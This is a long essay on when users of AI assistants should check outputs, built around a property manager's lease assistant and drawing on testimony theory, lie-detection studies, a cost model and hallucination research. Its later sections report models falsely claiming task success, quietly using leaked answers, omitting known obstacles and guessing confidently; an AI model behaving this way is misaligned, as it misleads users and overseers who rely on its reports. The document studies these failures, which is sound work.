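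Doubt is also less likely to spread with many AI outputs, because it depends on ambiguous evidence and these outputs can be checked. Nobody can look up whether a stranger's friendliness is sincere, but a manager who suspects a summary can check whether the lease requires three months' notice, and drop the suspicion if it does. Levy's warning applies best to outputs that are harder to check, such as a prediction of which tenants are likely to leave next year. No document contains the answer, and a manager who has begun to doubt the assistant could read a confident reply as glib and a cautious one as evasive.

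The comparison with a crowd also fits an AI assistant imperfectly. Sperber and colleagues stress that vigilance in the street is mutual, so everyone else's care partly protects each walker. An assistant that has misread a lease doesn't notice the manager's distraction and compensate for it. Sperber and colleagues also think the major risk in believing other people is dishonesty, since others are generally mistaken no more often than we are. With a lease assistant the more obvious risk is incompetence, and the manager can't assume it makes mistakes about as often as a person. It may be much better than the manager at finding a clause and much worse at adding up rents.

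### Tests, spot checks and insurance

Testing a system before trusting it is compatible with trust, since Nguyen, like Ferrario and colleagues, allows people to question something thoroughly and then stop. Tests can also help people trust something they already have good reason to trust. Beginning climbers may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still be unable to stop worrying. In Arno Ilgner's training method, they repeatedly climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off. The property manager's early comparisons with the leases may have had a similar effect.

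People can repeat such tests without giving up trust in between. A climber can check the rope before every climb and forget about it on the wall, and a manager can test the assistant after each update and then work from its summaries for a month. This becomes impossible only if the tests are so frequent that they leave no time for trust between them.

Spot checks are harder to classify. If the manager picks four of the forty summaries at random and compares them with the leases, the chance of finding at least one error is about 19 per cent when two of the forty are wrong, and about 95 per cent when half are. Spot checks are therefore a good way to discover that the assistant is bad at the job, but they do little to protect any particular letter. They mainly address the kind of general question about the assistant that Nguyen allows a trusting person to ask. The manager does question four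 summaries, but goes on accepting the other thirty-six. Choosing at random also makes it harder for doubts to spread, because the choice doesn't depend on what looks suspicious that day. The Friday review is compatible with trust for much the same reason, provided that the manager notes only oddities that come up during the work.

Philosophers disagree more sharply about contingency planning. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, describes a parent who trusts a teenager with the car for the weekend and buys extra insurance. Carter argues that the parent still trusts the teenager and remains open to betrayal, even without taking the car's safe return for granted. Insurance reduces the damage from a crash but doesn't make one less likely. Carter contrasts it with hiring a team to accompany the teenager, which is meant to prevent a crash. Levy takes the stricter view that people who plan for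 being let down don't fully trust. The word "fully" leaves room for a compromise, in which the parent trusts the teenager a little less than someone who buys no insurance.

Arnon Keren holds that trusting someone involves declining to take precautions against being let down. In a concession that matters for AI, Carter finds this plausible when people trust someone to tell the truth. The precaution would then be to look for more evidence, and anyone who does that no longer seems to be taking the speaker's word for it. With lease summaries, for example, the manager who reads the lease to guard against a wrong notice period isn't taking the assistant's word.

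The manager can still limit the damage without reading anything. Sending letters well before the deadline leaves time to correct a mistake, and backing up the files protects them if the assistant misfiles them. Neither precaution involves asking whether a particular output is right, so both are compatible with Nguyen's kind of trust. The manager could also leave the search for errors to the tenants, by asking them to reply if the dates in the letter don't match their copy of the lease.

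### Auditors and overseers

Because trust is an attitude that individuals have, an organisation can combine it with searching by having some people trust and others search. Levy defends default trust among academics partly on these grounds. No scientist could check more than a tiny minority of the work they depend on, but academic networks have many ways of detecting deception, spread across many people. In the property office, a colleague could compare a batch of summaries with the leases every month while the manager went on trusting the assistant. The colleague would not be trusting the summaries under inspection, but needn't distrust them either, since an auditor can look carefully and expect to find nothing wrong. The danger is that each may assume the other is catching the errors.

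The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can monitor their operation properly, including by detecting and dealing with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to override the output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. A tool that only summarises leases would not normally count as high-risk.

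An overseer who inspects outputs to find anomalies is doing the search that Hauswald thinks is incompatible with trust. The overseer's job is to withhold trust from whatever they inspect, so this is not an objection to Article 14. Awareness of over-reliance is a weaker safeguard than this search, because an overseer could know all about over-reliance and still approve every recommendation, just as Nguyen's memory researcher knows that memory is fallible and still acts on what she remembers.

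### The advice to verify always

Users often hear advice that seems to contradict Hauswald's. In the United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that people must always question AI, whether they are leading a country or asking a chatbot about a personal decision. Marwala compares an AI system to an exceptionally capable junior analyst, whom nobody should leave unsupervised when the consequences are significant. Marwala treats verification as a necessary part of the system, so an organisation estimating AI's savings should subtract the cost of catching its errors.

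This advice has a clear advantage over Hauswald's because it doesn't depend on warning signs. A manager who opens the lease will find the error even if the summary looks exactly like a correct one.

But nobody could follow the advice without limit. A manager who compares a summary with the lease trusts the scanned copy and their own eyesight, and one who asks a second AI system has to trust that system or verify its answer too. Checking also takes time from other work. Levy observes that scientists who spent more time checking would have less time to build on other people's results.

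Marwala asks for less than that. Marwala wants people to actively check AI where speed isn't critical and to have the authority to reject its recommendations when the stakes are high, but accepts that a farm sensor less accurate than a laboratory can be valuable if farmers treat its readings as estimates. Marwala recommends trusting AI enough to use it but never enough to obey it, and most philosophers would call the first part of that reliance. The remaining disagreement is that Marwala would have users question the system as a habit, while Hauswald would let them stop questioning it until something looks wrong.

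The claim that searching for errors is incompatible with trust doesn't show which of these starting points is right. It would be a reason not to search only if users had to trust the system, and Hauswald's argument doesn't require that. If the claim is true, people who face serious harm from an error can give up trust and keep searching, as trail runners do on a wooden bridge and as a pharmacist does when checking every dose an AI system recommends before giving it to a patient.

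Doing without trust takes up attention, even when nobody takes offence. Nguyen notes that experienced climbers can give the climb their full attention because they don't have to think about the rope. A pharmacist who checks every dose has less attention for everything else. So it makes sense to withhold trust selectively. The property manager can check the lease before sending any letter that ends a tenancy, since this takes a few minutes and a wrong date could cost months of rent. For routine reminders, the manager can go on trusting the summaries.

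## Theory of testimony and a cost calculation: when watching for signs pays

A user who trusts selectively has to decide which outputs to check, and warning signs can guide that decision only if people notice them. Philosophers who study testimony, meaning what people learn from being told things, disagree about whether hearers gain anything by watching for signs. Much of their dispute depends on experiments in which people try to spot liars and mostly fail. The experiments provide little direct evidence about faulty lease summaries, but they show which quantities matter, including the hit rate, which is the share of wrong statements or outputs that prompt doubt, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct ones that do.

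### What Fricker asks of hearers

Fricker requires hearers to stay sensitive to signs of untrustworthiness because false statements are common on some subjects. If many things of a kind lack a property, it is unreasonable to infer that one of them has it merely because it belongs to that kind.

Fricker defines speakers as trustworthy about a particular statement if they are sincere, meaning they believe it, and competent, meaning they would be right if they sincerely said it. Fricker thinks insincerity usually shows in a speaker's manner, because few people are expert at hiding it. An alert hearer who notices nothing wrong may therefore take a speaker to be sincere.

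Honest mistakes are harder to spot. Fricker lets hearers presume competence only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, hearers need to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. A property manager can believe a new tenant who says where they work, but needs to know more about the tenant before believing their explanation of the law on notice periods. Fricker adds that when a lot depends on a statement, people are less ready to accept it without checking the speaker's credentials.

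### How well people detect lies

Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, accepts that people monitor speakers for dishonesty but argues that this monitoring does them little good. In a typical experiment, participants watch recordings of people making statements, half of them lies, and judge which are which. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, describes an analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo that pooled 206 studies with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Police officers and other professionals did not do significantly better than students, and an earlier review found no correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy.

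One reason is that people look for the wrong signs. When researchers asked people in 75 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, almost 64 per cent mentioned avoiding eye contact. *The evolution of testimony* (Michaelian, 2013) reports that 35 of 46 studies found no relationship between looking away and lying. Five found that liars looked away more, and six found that truth-tellers did. Some signs are genuine, such as a higher-pitched voice and fewer details, but they are weak.

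People also have a strong tendency to believe, which the average does not show. In the figures Michaelian uses, they recognise only 34.9 per cent of lies (the hit rate). They correctly accept 77.9 per cent of true statements and mistake the other 22.1 per cent for lies (the false-alarm rate).

Suppose people hear 1,000 statements, 900 of them honest. Someone who trusts blindly accepts all of them, including the 100 lies. Someone who monitors as accurately as the people in the experiments did accepts about 701 honest statements and 65 lies. The share of honest statements among those accepted rises only from 90 to 91.5 per cent, and monitoring means rejecting 199 honest statements to avoid 35 lies. Michaelian concludes that monitoring is about as good as blind trust, and possibly worse if the number of truths people learn also matters.

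That conclusion depends on how much harm the lies do. A hearer who would lose their savings by believing one of the 35 lies might give up 199 harmless truths to avoid it. The conclusion also assumes that hearers discard whatever they doubt. A property manager who doubts a lease summary can check the lease, and if the summary was right, they lose only a few minutes.

Fricker raised a different objection, that people who are bad at detecting lies in the laboratory may be good at it in ordinary life. Graham replies that the pooled studies include lies told in criminal interrogations and lies to romantic partners, and that the results were much the same. Honest people who fear that nobody will believe them also tend to look deceptive, as Desdemona does to Othello.

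People do discover lies, but usually later and through evidence other than the liar's behaviour. Michaelian describes a study by Hee Sun Park and colleagues of how people had found out that someone had lied to them. Information from third parties played a part in about 52 per cent of cases, physical evidence in about 31 per cent, and the liar's behaviour in about 11 per cent. Behaviour was enough by itself in only about 2 per cent. Fewer than 15 per cent of the discoveries came at the time of the lie. The study can't show how many lies people never discover.

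### Whether vigilance keeps speakers honest

Blind trust works well in this calculation because most speakers are honest. *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (Sperber, 2013), a reply to Michaelian, argues that this honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. Sperber and colleagues had already suggested in their earlier paper that vigilance limits the situations in which lying benefits the speaker. If so, comparing two individual hearers misses much of the benefit of monitoring. A person who trusts blindly can do well because other people are vigilant, but if everyone stopped monitoring, there would be more lies.

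Michaelian thinks hearers miss too many lies to deter liars. Liars do risk exposure later, when physical evidence or another witness contradicts them, and they may then get a bad reputation. They may also feel guilty, and lying takes mental effort because they have to suppress the truth and keep their story consistent. Michaelian doesn't count discovering a lie later as vigilance. If it did count, the two positions would be closer, since someone deciding whether to lie has reason to fear both immediate and later exposure.

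Whichever view of people is right, this benefit of vigilance mostly disappears with a lease assistant, because the assistant doesn't misread fewer leases when the manager is hard to fool. If many users report errors, the vendor may correct the fault, but that improvement comes later.

Michaelian also borrows an explanation from the communication researcher Timothy Levine for why people detect lies slightly better than chance. Suppose nearly everyone scores about 55 on a test with 100 true-or-false questions. Each student might know a little, or ten questions might be so easy that everyone gets them right and the other 90 so hard that everyone guesses. Levine thinks lie detection resembles the second case, in which almost anyone can spot a few of the liars and the rest give no useful signs.

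On this view, people don't need to monitor constantly, even unconsciously. They accept what they hear by default and start checking deliberately when something unusual catches their attention. Michaelian argues that the attention needed to understand a speaker is enough to reveal the unusual behaviour. This resembles the disposition that Hauswald recommends to users of AI, and it offers another explanation of how people can notice signs without looking for them. But it works only for faults that people notice just by understanding what they hear, and they may not notice a clash between two dates that way.

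### The argument that monitoring is redundant

Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, asks whether people must monitor speakers to gain knowledge from them. Herbert argues against those who say yes on reliabilist grounds. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Herbert argues that most people tell the truth because of a social norm, since liars risk resentment and punishment and often feel ashamed, so simply accepting what people say is already a reliable process.

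Herbert compares this to drawing marbles from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue marbles. Someone who inspects each marble will tend to draw red ones, but so will someone wearing a blindfold. If all that matters is a tendency to draw red, inspection is redundant. Herbert claims only that blind trust is reliable wherever monitoring is, not that monitoring is unreliable.

Herbert grants, for the sake of argument, that monitoring is more reliable than blind trust, but denies that this makes it necessary for knowledge. It would be necessary only if knowledge required the most reliable method available. In that case, if shops began selling glasses that were more accurate than normal eyesight, nobody could know anything by looking without them. Herbert concludes that anyone who thinks knowledge requires monitoring must appeal to something besides reliability, such as rationality or intellectual virtue.

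This is a good argument about what knowledge requires, but users of AI also have to decide what to do. Reliability depends on how often a method goes wrong, not on what happens when it does. It wouldn't be worth taking off the blindfold if drawing a blue marble cost a penny, but almost anyone would look if it cost a month's wages, even though drawing blindfolded is equally reliable in both cases. A manager may know the notice period from a summary that is usually right and still have good reason to open the lease before evicting someone.

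Herbert's reason for expecting honesty also doesn't apply to AI. Fear of resentment or shame about lying doesn't keep a lease assistant truthful. Users need other reasons to think it reliable, such as tests on the kind of document they give it. Herbert stresses that reliability depends on the environment, just as eyesight is reliable in daylight but not in thick fog. An assistant that reads typed leases well may misread handwritten ones.

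### From lies to malfunctions

The 54 per cent figure comes from experiments on deception, so it does not estimate how often people catch faulty AI outputs. A swapped date or a wrong sum is a failure of competence, not sincerity. Michaelian explicitly sets aside how well people monitor for incompetence. Sperber and colleagues, who worry mainly about dishonesty, write that the value of vigilance towards competence would depend on its "cost and reliability".

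The signs are different too. People trying to catch a liar watch the speaker's manner, but a lease summary has no manner to watch. The manager has to notice that the dates are impossible or that they conflict with something he or she remembers. Herbert distinguishes monitoring that looks outwards, for example at a speaker's behaviour, from monitoring that only checks a statement against the hearer's own beliefs, and accepts that the deception experiments may not affect the second kind. A manager who remembers negotiating three months' notice could therefore be much better at catching a wrong summary than at catching a lying tenant.

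Fricker's advice about competence is harder to apply to AI because it relies on what everyone knows about people, such as that a person who can explain a repair clause can probably add up three rents. An AI system may do one well and the other badly, so users can't start by presuming it competent on a list of easy subjects, as they can with a stranger.

Fricker would rather judge speakers by understanding their psychology than by counting how often they have been right. With AI it makes sense to reverse this preference, since few users can explain why a system makes a particular mistake but many can compare its outputs with the facts. Fricker mentions a "barometer" approach, in which someone looks for correlations between the sounds that creatures make and how things are, without treating the creatures as agents. Fricker does not count this as testimony and thinks it would yield little when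 applied to human language. But the approach is a practical way to assess a lease assistant, because the manager can check its answers against the leases.

The deception experiments weaken Lange's contrast between AI systems and human authorities, who may show "epistemic failure markers" such as hesitation. People have much less useful information than they think about whether others are lying. Hesitation makes a speaker seem dishonest but is a poor sign of dishonesty. It may be a better sign of ignorance, which is closer to Lange's concern. But the experiments on lying don't show how much worse off users of AI are than people listening to human experts, if they are worse off at all.

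An output can also seem reassuring for no good reason. A paper from January 2026 describes features such as fluency as "honest non-signals", because a chatbot's fluency is genuine but doesn't carry the information it would in a person. Biologists' work on animal signals helps explain why. A peacock's impressive tail is a sign of quality because a weak bird would find it harder to produce. Michaelian notes that this difference in difficulty matters, not how difficult the signal is to produce overall. People usually find it easier to talk fluently about subjects they know, so their fluency is some evidence of knowledge, but a language model can state a wrong notice period as fluently as the right one.

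If fluency is equally common in right and wrong outputs, it shouldn't change the manager's estimate of how likely an error is. It may still affect how the manager feels about the summary. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did. Michaelian points out that this doesn't show the judgements were accurate. People may form equally quick and stable impressions of a well-written summary, with no better basis.

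The three invented tribunal decisions in the property manager's legal note illustrate the new challenge Magnus sees in judging chatbots. An amateurish layout or an odd tone might reveal a fraudulent website, but an assistant can present an invented decision in the same format and tone as a real one. Knowing who wrote the note doesn't help much either, because the same assistant wrote the accurate lease summaries.

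Levine's explanation of lie detection may apply to AI better than the accuracy figures do. If a few AI errors are obvious and the rest look exactly like correct outputs, the share of errors that users catch depends more on the errors than on the user. Almost anyone who reads both dates will notice if an AI says a lease ends before it begins, but nobody will notice a plausible but wrong notice period without the lease or another source. Telling users to be more suspicious would then produce more false alarms without catching many more errors.

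### What each policy costs

To decide whether watching for signs is worthwhile, a user can compare it with never checking and with checking everything. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *e* is the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong.
- *L* is the loss from an error that the user doesn't detect.
- *c* is the cost of a check, assumed for now to find any error.
- *h* is the hit rate.
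- *f* is the false-alarm rate.

A user who never checks suffers the loss whenever an output is wrong, so the average loss per output is *eL*. Checking everything costs *c* per output and prevents every loss.

A user who checks outputs only after noticing a sign of malfunction will check some that are wrong and some that are correct. Wrong outputs that prompt doubt make up a share *he* of all outputs, and correct outputs that prompt doubt make up a share *f*(1 − *e*). The remaining errors, a share *e*(1 − *h*), go unchecked and cause the full loss *L*. If each check costs *c*, the average cost per output is therefore *c*[*he* + *f*(1 − *e*)] + *e*(1 − *h*)*L*.

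Suppose, with invented figures, that the manager's assistant produces 1,000 summaries, of which 2 per cent are wrong. A check takes 5 minutes, and the manager has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. An undetected error takes 100 minutes to put right in a routine letter and is counted as the equivalent of 1,000 minutes in a letter that ends a tenancy. The table gives the total in minutes.

| Policy | Loss of 100, hit rate 60% | Loss of 100, hit rate 10% | Loss of 1,000, hit rate 60% |
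|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Check everything | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Check on signs | 1,105 | 2,055 | 8,305 |

With routine letters and a hit rate of 60 per cent, the manager doubts 12 of the 20 wrong summaries and 49 of the 980 correct ones. The 61 checks take 305 minutes and the 8 missed errors take another 800, which is much less time in total than either alternative requires. At a hit rate of 10 per cent, the manager still makes the 49 unnecessary checks but catches only 2 errors, and would do slightly better to ignore the signs. Checking on signs beats never checking only if the hit rate is above about 13 per cent.

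A check is worth making only if the chance that the output is wrong exceeds *c*/*L*, the point at which the expected saving equals the cost of the check. For routine letters this threshold is 5 per cent. At the higher hit rate, about 20 per cent of the summaries that prompt doubt are wrong, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the others, so only those that prompt doubt are worth checking. At the lower hit rate, only about 4 per cent of the summaries that prompt doubt are wrong, so even these are not worth checking.

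When a mistake wastes 1,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. Even summaries that look fine are wrong more often than that, so the manager should check them all. Checking only when there are signs of error would take less time overall only if the hit rate exceeded about 77 per cent. If the hit rate stays at 60 per cent, checking on signs takes the least time overall for losses between about 25 minutes and just under 10 hours. Below that range the manager should never check, and above it always.

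The false-alarm rate matters as much as the hit rate when most outputs are correct. If the manager's hit and false-alarm rates on routine summaries matched those in the lie-detection studies, the manager would lose about 2,420 minutes by checking in response to signs, more than by never checking. The manager would catch 7 wrong summaries, a third of all errors, but would also check about 217 correct ones. These rates come from a different task and don't predict how people respond to AI.

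Becoming more suspicious can therefore backfire. Suppose the manager starts doubting summaries on weaker grounds, which raises the hit rate from 60 to 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent. The manager now misses 4 errors instead of 8, but the total time lost on routine letters rises from 1,105 to 1,460 minutes.

The formula also leaves out the time and effort of noticing signs. These may be close to zero if the manager notices signs during ordinary reading. But Michaelian argues that monitoring people takes mental resources beyond those needed to understand them, and reading each summary suspiciously would also take time. In the best case for routine letters, checking when signs appear saves 895 minutes compared with never checking. That saving would disappear if watching for signs added more than about 54 seconds to the reading of each summary. Hauswald's distinction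 therefore has some practical importance, because a deliberate search takes time and effort with every summary, while readiness to doubt takes little until a sign appears.

### What the model leaves out

Real checks sometimes miss errors. If each check found only 80 per cent of them, the total for routine letters would be 5,400 minutes when checking every letter and, at the higher hit rate, 1,345 when checking only those with signs of error. For the more serious letters, the total when checking everything would rise from 5,000 minutes to 9,000, which would give the manager reason to look for a better check. A second AI system that tends to misread the same clauses would be a poor choice, even if it were fast.

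Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose that all 20 wrong summaries come from leases drafted by the same solicitor, and that the manager has an independent 10 per cent chance of doubting each one. The chance of doubting at least one is about 88 per cent. If the manager then checks every lease from that solicitor, even a poor hit rate may uncover the whole cluster. But the chances may not be independent. If the assistant misreads a clause in the same plausible way every time, all 20 errors may go unnoticed. The formula gives the average cost, so a manager who couldn't survive the worst outcome should check more than the average suggests.

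A person's attention may also fade. If the manager's hit rate were 60 per cent for the first 500 routine summaries and 10 per cent for the rest, the total would be 1,580 minutes. Overall, checking on signs would still be better than never checking, but not in the second half. The manager might not notice the change, because a week with few doubts feels the same whether the assistant has improved or the manager has stopped paying attention.

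Users seldom know their hit rate. They can count the errors that made them suspicious, but they don't learn of the ones they missed unless a tenant complains or someone compares the summaries with the leases. This also makes the error rate hard to estimate. To find out whether checking only suspicious summaries is good enough, the manager has to check some that show no sign of error, at least for a while.

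## Tests of AI systems: whether wrong outputs carry warning signs

A manager's hit rate depends partly on attention and partly on whether the assistant's wrong outputs carry signs to notice. Developers publish some evidence about the second factor in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The cards include figures on how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined to answer, and on how often it misreports its own work. Neither figure measures how many wrong answers contradict themselves or otherwise look odd.

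### Six warning signs

The table lists six signs that a property manager could meet, and what the manager has to do to see each one.

| Sign | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within an answer | The lease ends before it begins | Comparing two parts of the summary |
| Conflict with known facts | One month's notice, where the manager negotiated three | Remembering the negotiation |
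| Stated uncertainty | A remark that the notice clause is hard to read | Reading the remark |
| Reported tool failure | A message that two pages of the scan did not load | Reading the message |
| Different answer on repetition | Three months at first, one month on a second request | Asking again |
| Source that does not exist | An invented tribunal decision | Looking for the decision |

A user can notice the first four signs in ordinary reading, but will see the other two only by repeating the request or looking for the source. People sometimes do that for reasons other than checking, as when the manager wanted to attach a tribunal decision to a letter. Otherwise, it is an active search for errors, so a user who is merely ready to doubt will usually miss both signs.

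Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe an error that only repetition exposes. In May 2025 they asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, any of which would have looked correct on its own.

Repeating a question can also falsely reassure the user. The same model, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time, though the word has only one. If it gave each number half the time, two answers would match half the time, and the user would take the match as confirmation of a wrong number.

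An error can also show none of the six signs, as when the assistant gives the same plausible but wrong notice period every time the manager asks. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and observe that the best models rarely produce nonsense. They add that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of the safer "sometime in autumn". Precision is therefore no better a guide to accuracy than fluency, the best-known example of a trait that doesn't indicate whether an answer is right.

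### Why training can reward confident guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. To show that this produces errors even if the text contains none, they compare writing statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. The test for the sorting task consists half of valid statements and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can take it, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. If |*V*| is the number of valid statements, then:

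error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small too. If nothing in the training text distinguishes the right date from the others, the model does little better than chance at telling them apart, so the misclassification rate is close to one half and the error rate is close to 1.

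Birthdays follow no pattern, so the bound implies that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

The argument also suggests that models are likely to keep making errors where true and false statements look alike, which is also where users have most trouble spotting errors. By contrast, models seldom misspell words, because spelling has patterns they can learn.

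Later training is supposed to reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

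"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*). This is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of −1 if it answers.

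This threshold resembles the manager's own. For routine letters, the earlier calculation showed that a check was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 5 per cent, so the manager would want the assistant to flag any date with less than a 95 per cent chance of being right. The matching penalty is 19 points. For letters that end a tenancy, the threshold is 99.5 per cent and the penalty is 199 points. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms in this way, because the harms differ between users and uses. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them.

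They identify an incentive but don't measure how much guessing it causes. Developers have made progress despite it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still did so.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise guessing. Models answer factual questions without web access, and the main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on this score and on factual recall, but only 15th on a measure of how often models decline to answer instead of answering wrongly.

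These rankings are compatible. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model gets 80 right and 15 wrong and declines 5, while another gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines 40. The stronger model scores higher, 65 against 40, when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, and both models are wrong in about one in six of the answers they give. But when the stronger model lacks the right answer, it declines only a quarter of the time, compared with four-fifths for the weaker one. A user who relies on "I don't know" as a warning would see it less often with the stronger model.

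In September 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 0.57 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics. This score means that at most 21.5 per cent of the answers were wrong, and the share would be that high only if the model never abstained.

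Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The test deducts one point per mistake, and Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower, within the margin of error, so its additional answers, taken together, must have been about as likely to be wrong as right. Answering at those odds is reasonable under that scoring rule, but it is a poor policy for a manager who wants a warning whenever the chance of error exceeds 5 per cent.

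The test is more useful to the manager for judging the note on notice law than the lease summaries, since the assistant has each lease to work from when it writes a summary. It is also a coarse measure of calibration, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy, because it records whether a model answered but not how sure the answer sounded. Kalai and colleagues suggest a finer method, asking the same questions at several confidence thresholds and comparing the error rates. If a model told to answer only when it is over 90 per cent confident still gets a quarter of its answers wrong, its choice to answer is weak evidence that it is right.

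Calibration can also fail on matters of judgement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's findings from a November 2026 exercise on biological risks, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable of supporting literature reviews but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". For instance, the model overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. This was an overall assessment of the exercise, not a measured error rate. Poor calibration about novelty matters because users can look up a birthday, but often ask an AI system about novelty precisely because they don't know the field.

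### False reports of success

When an AI system works through a task by itself, the user may see little except its final report. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which this report contradicted what the model had done. On tasks shared by several models, the classifier flagged 0.18 per cent of episodes for Mythos 5.1, 0.59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 (the oldest model compared), and between 0.16 and 0.30 per cent for other recent models.

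The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. The figures are also shares of all episodes, whereas a user needs to know how often a failed task is reported as a success. If one episode in ten failed and every false report came from a failed episode, a rate of 0.18 per cent of all episodes would be 1.8 per cent of failed episodes.

Anthropic also had AI investigators probe Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated sessions, with Mythos 5 as the judge. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than previous models for falsely claiming to have completed tasks. These scores are averages on a scale of severity or frequency, so a user can compare models with them but can't work out how many reports to doubt.

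Results depend heavily on what the test counts. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's review of Anthropic's June system card, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6 per cent for Fable 5 and 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another test, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1 per cent of the time, though the sample was small.

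Copied code may work, so this isn't a false report of success in the ordinary sense. But a user who believes the model solved the problem will expect it to solve the next one, even though the files may not contain the answer to that one.

Progress has not been steady at OpenAI either. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the way the model reported its work to users was one reason for holding it back. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, has a section on "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz) quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

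Such an omission deprives the user of a warning sign. If the lease assistant can't open three of the forty files and fills the gaps with typical terms, a note naming those files would show the manager which leases to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a similar case, a broken search tool, among its tests of whether the model deceives users.

### What developers ask of their models

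OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists an instruction to express uncertainty among the provisions of the February 2025 version. This instruction is a guideline, a default that context can override, while the rule against lying ranks a level higher. A model that leaves a known obstacle out of its report may not have stated anything false, but it has failed to express uncertainty where the user most needed it.

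Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists it with truthfulness and non-deception, and describes it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Anthropic assesses all three as part of Claude's adherence to its constitution, which describes the values Anthropic trains Claude towards.

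By that standard, the extra answers from Mythos 5.1 look like a step backwards, since about half of them were wrong. But the standard sets no number for "low", so a developer could reply that a 50 per cent chance of being right is high enough for a quiz. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose would make the standard testable by adding a threshold. A developer could publish results for several thresholds, so that a pharmacist and a quiz player could each look up the results for the threshold they need.

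In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) propose basing trust in an AI system on properties that other people can verify: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. They also call for technical systems that track where information comes from. Under this proposal, a model's own statement that it is confident would not be enough.

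### When the fault also spoils the report

An assistant's stated uncertainty and its reports of tool failures come from the same system as its answer. If the assistant misreads "three months" as "one month", it may base its confidence on the misreading and present the date without a hedge. The birthday test is a small example of this problem, because DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates even though it was told to answer only if it knew.

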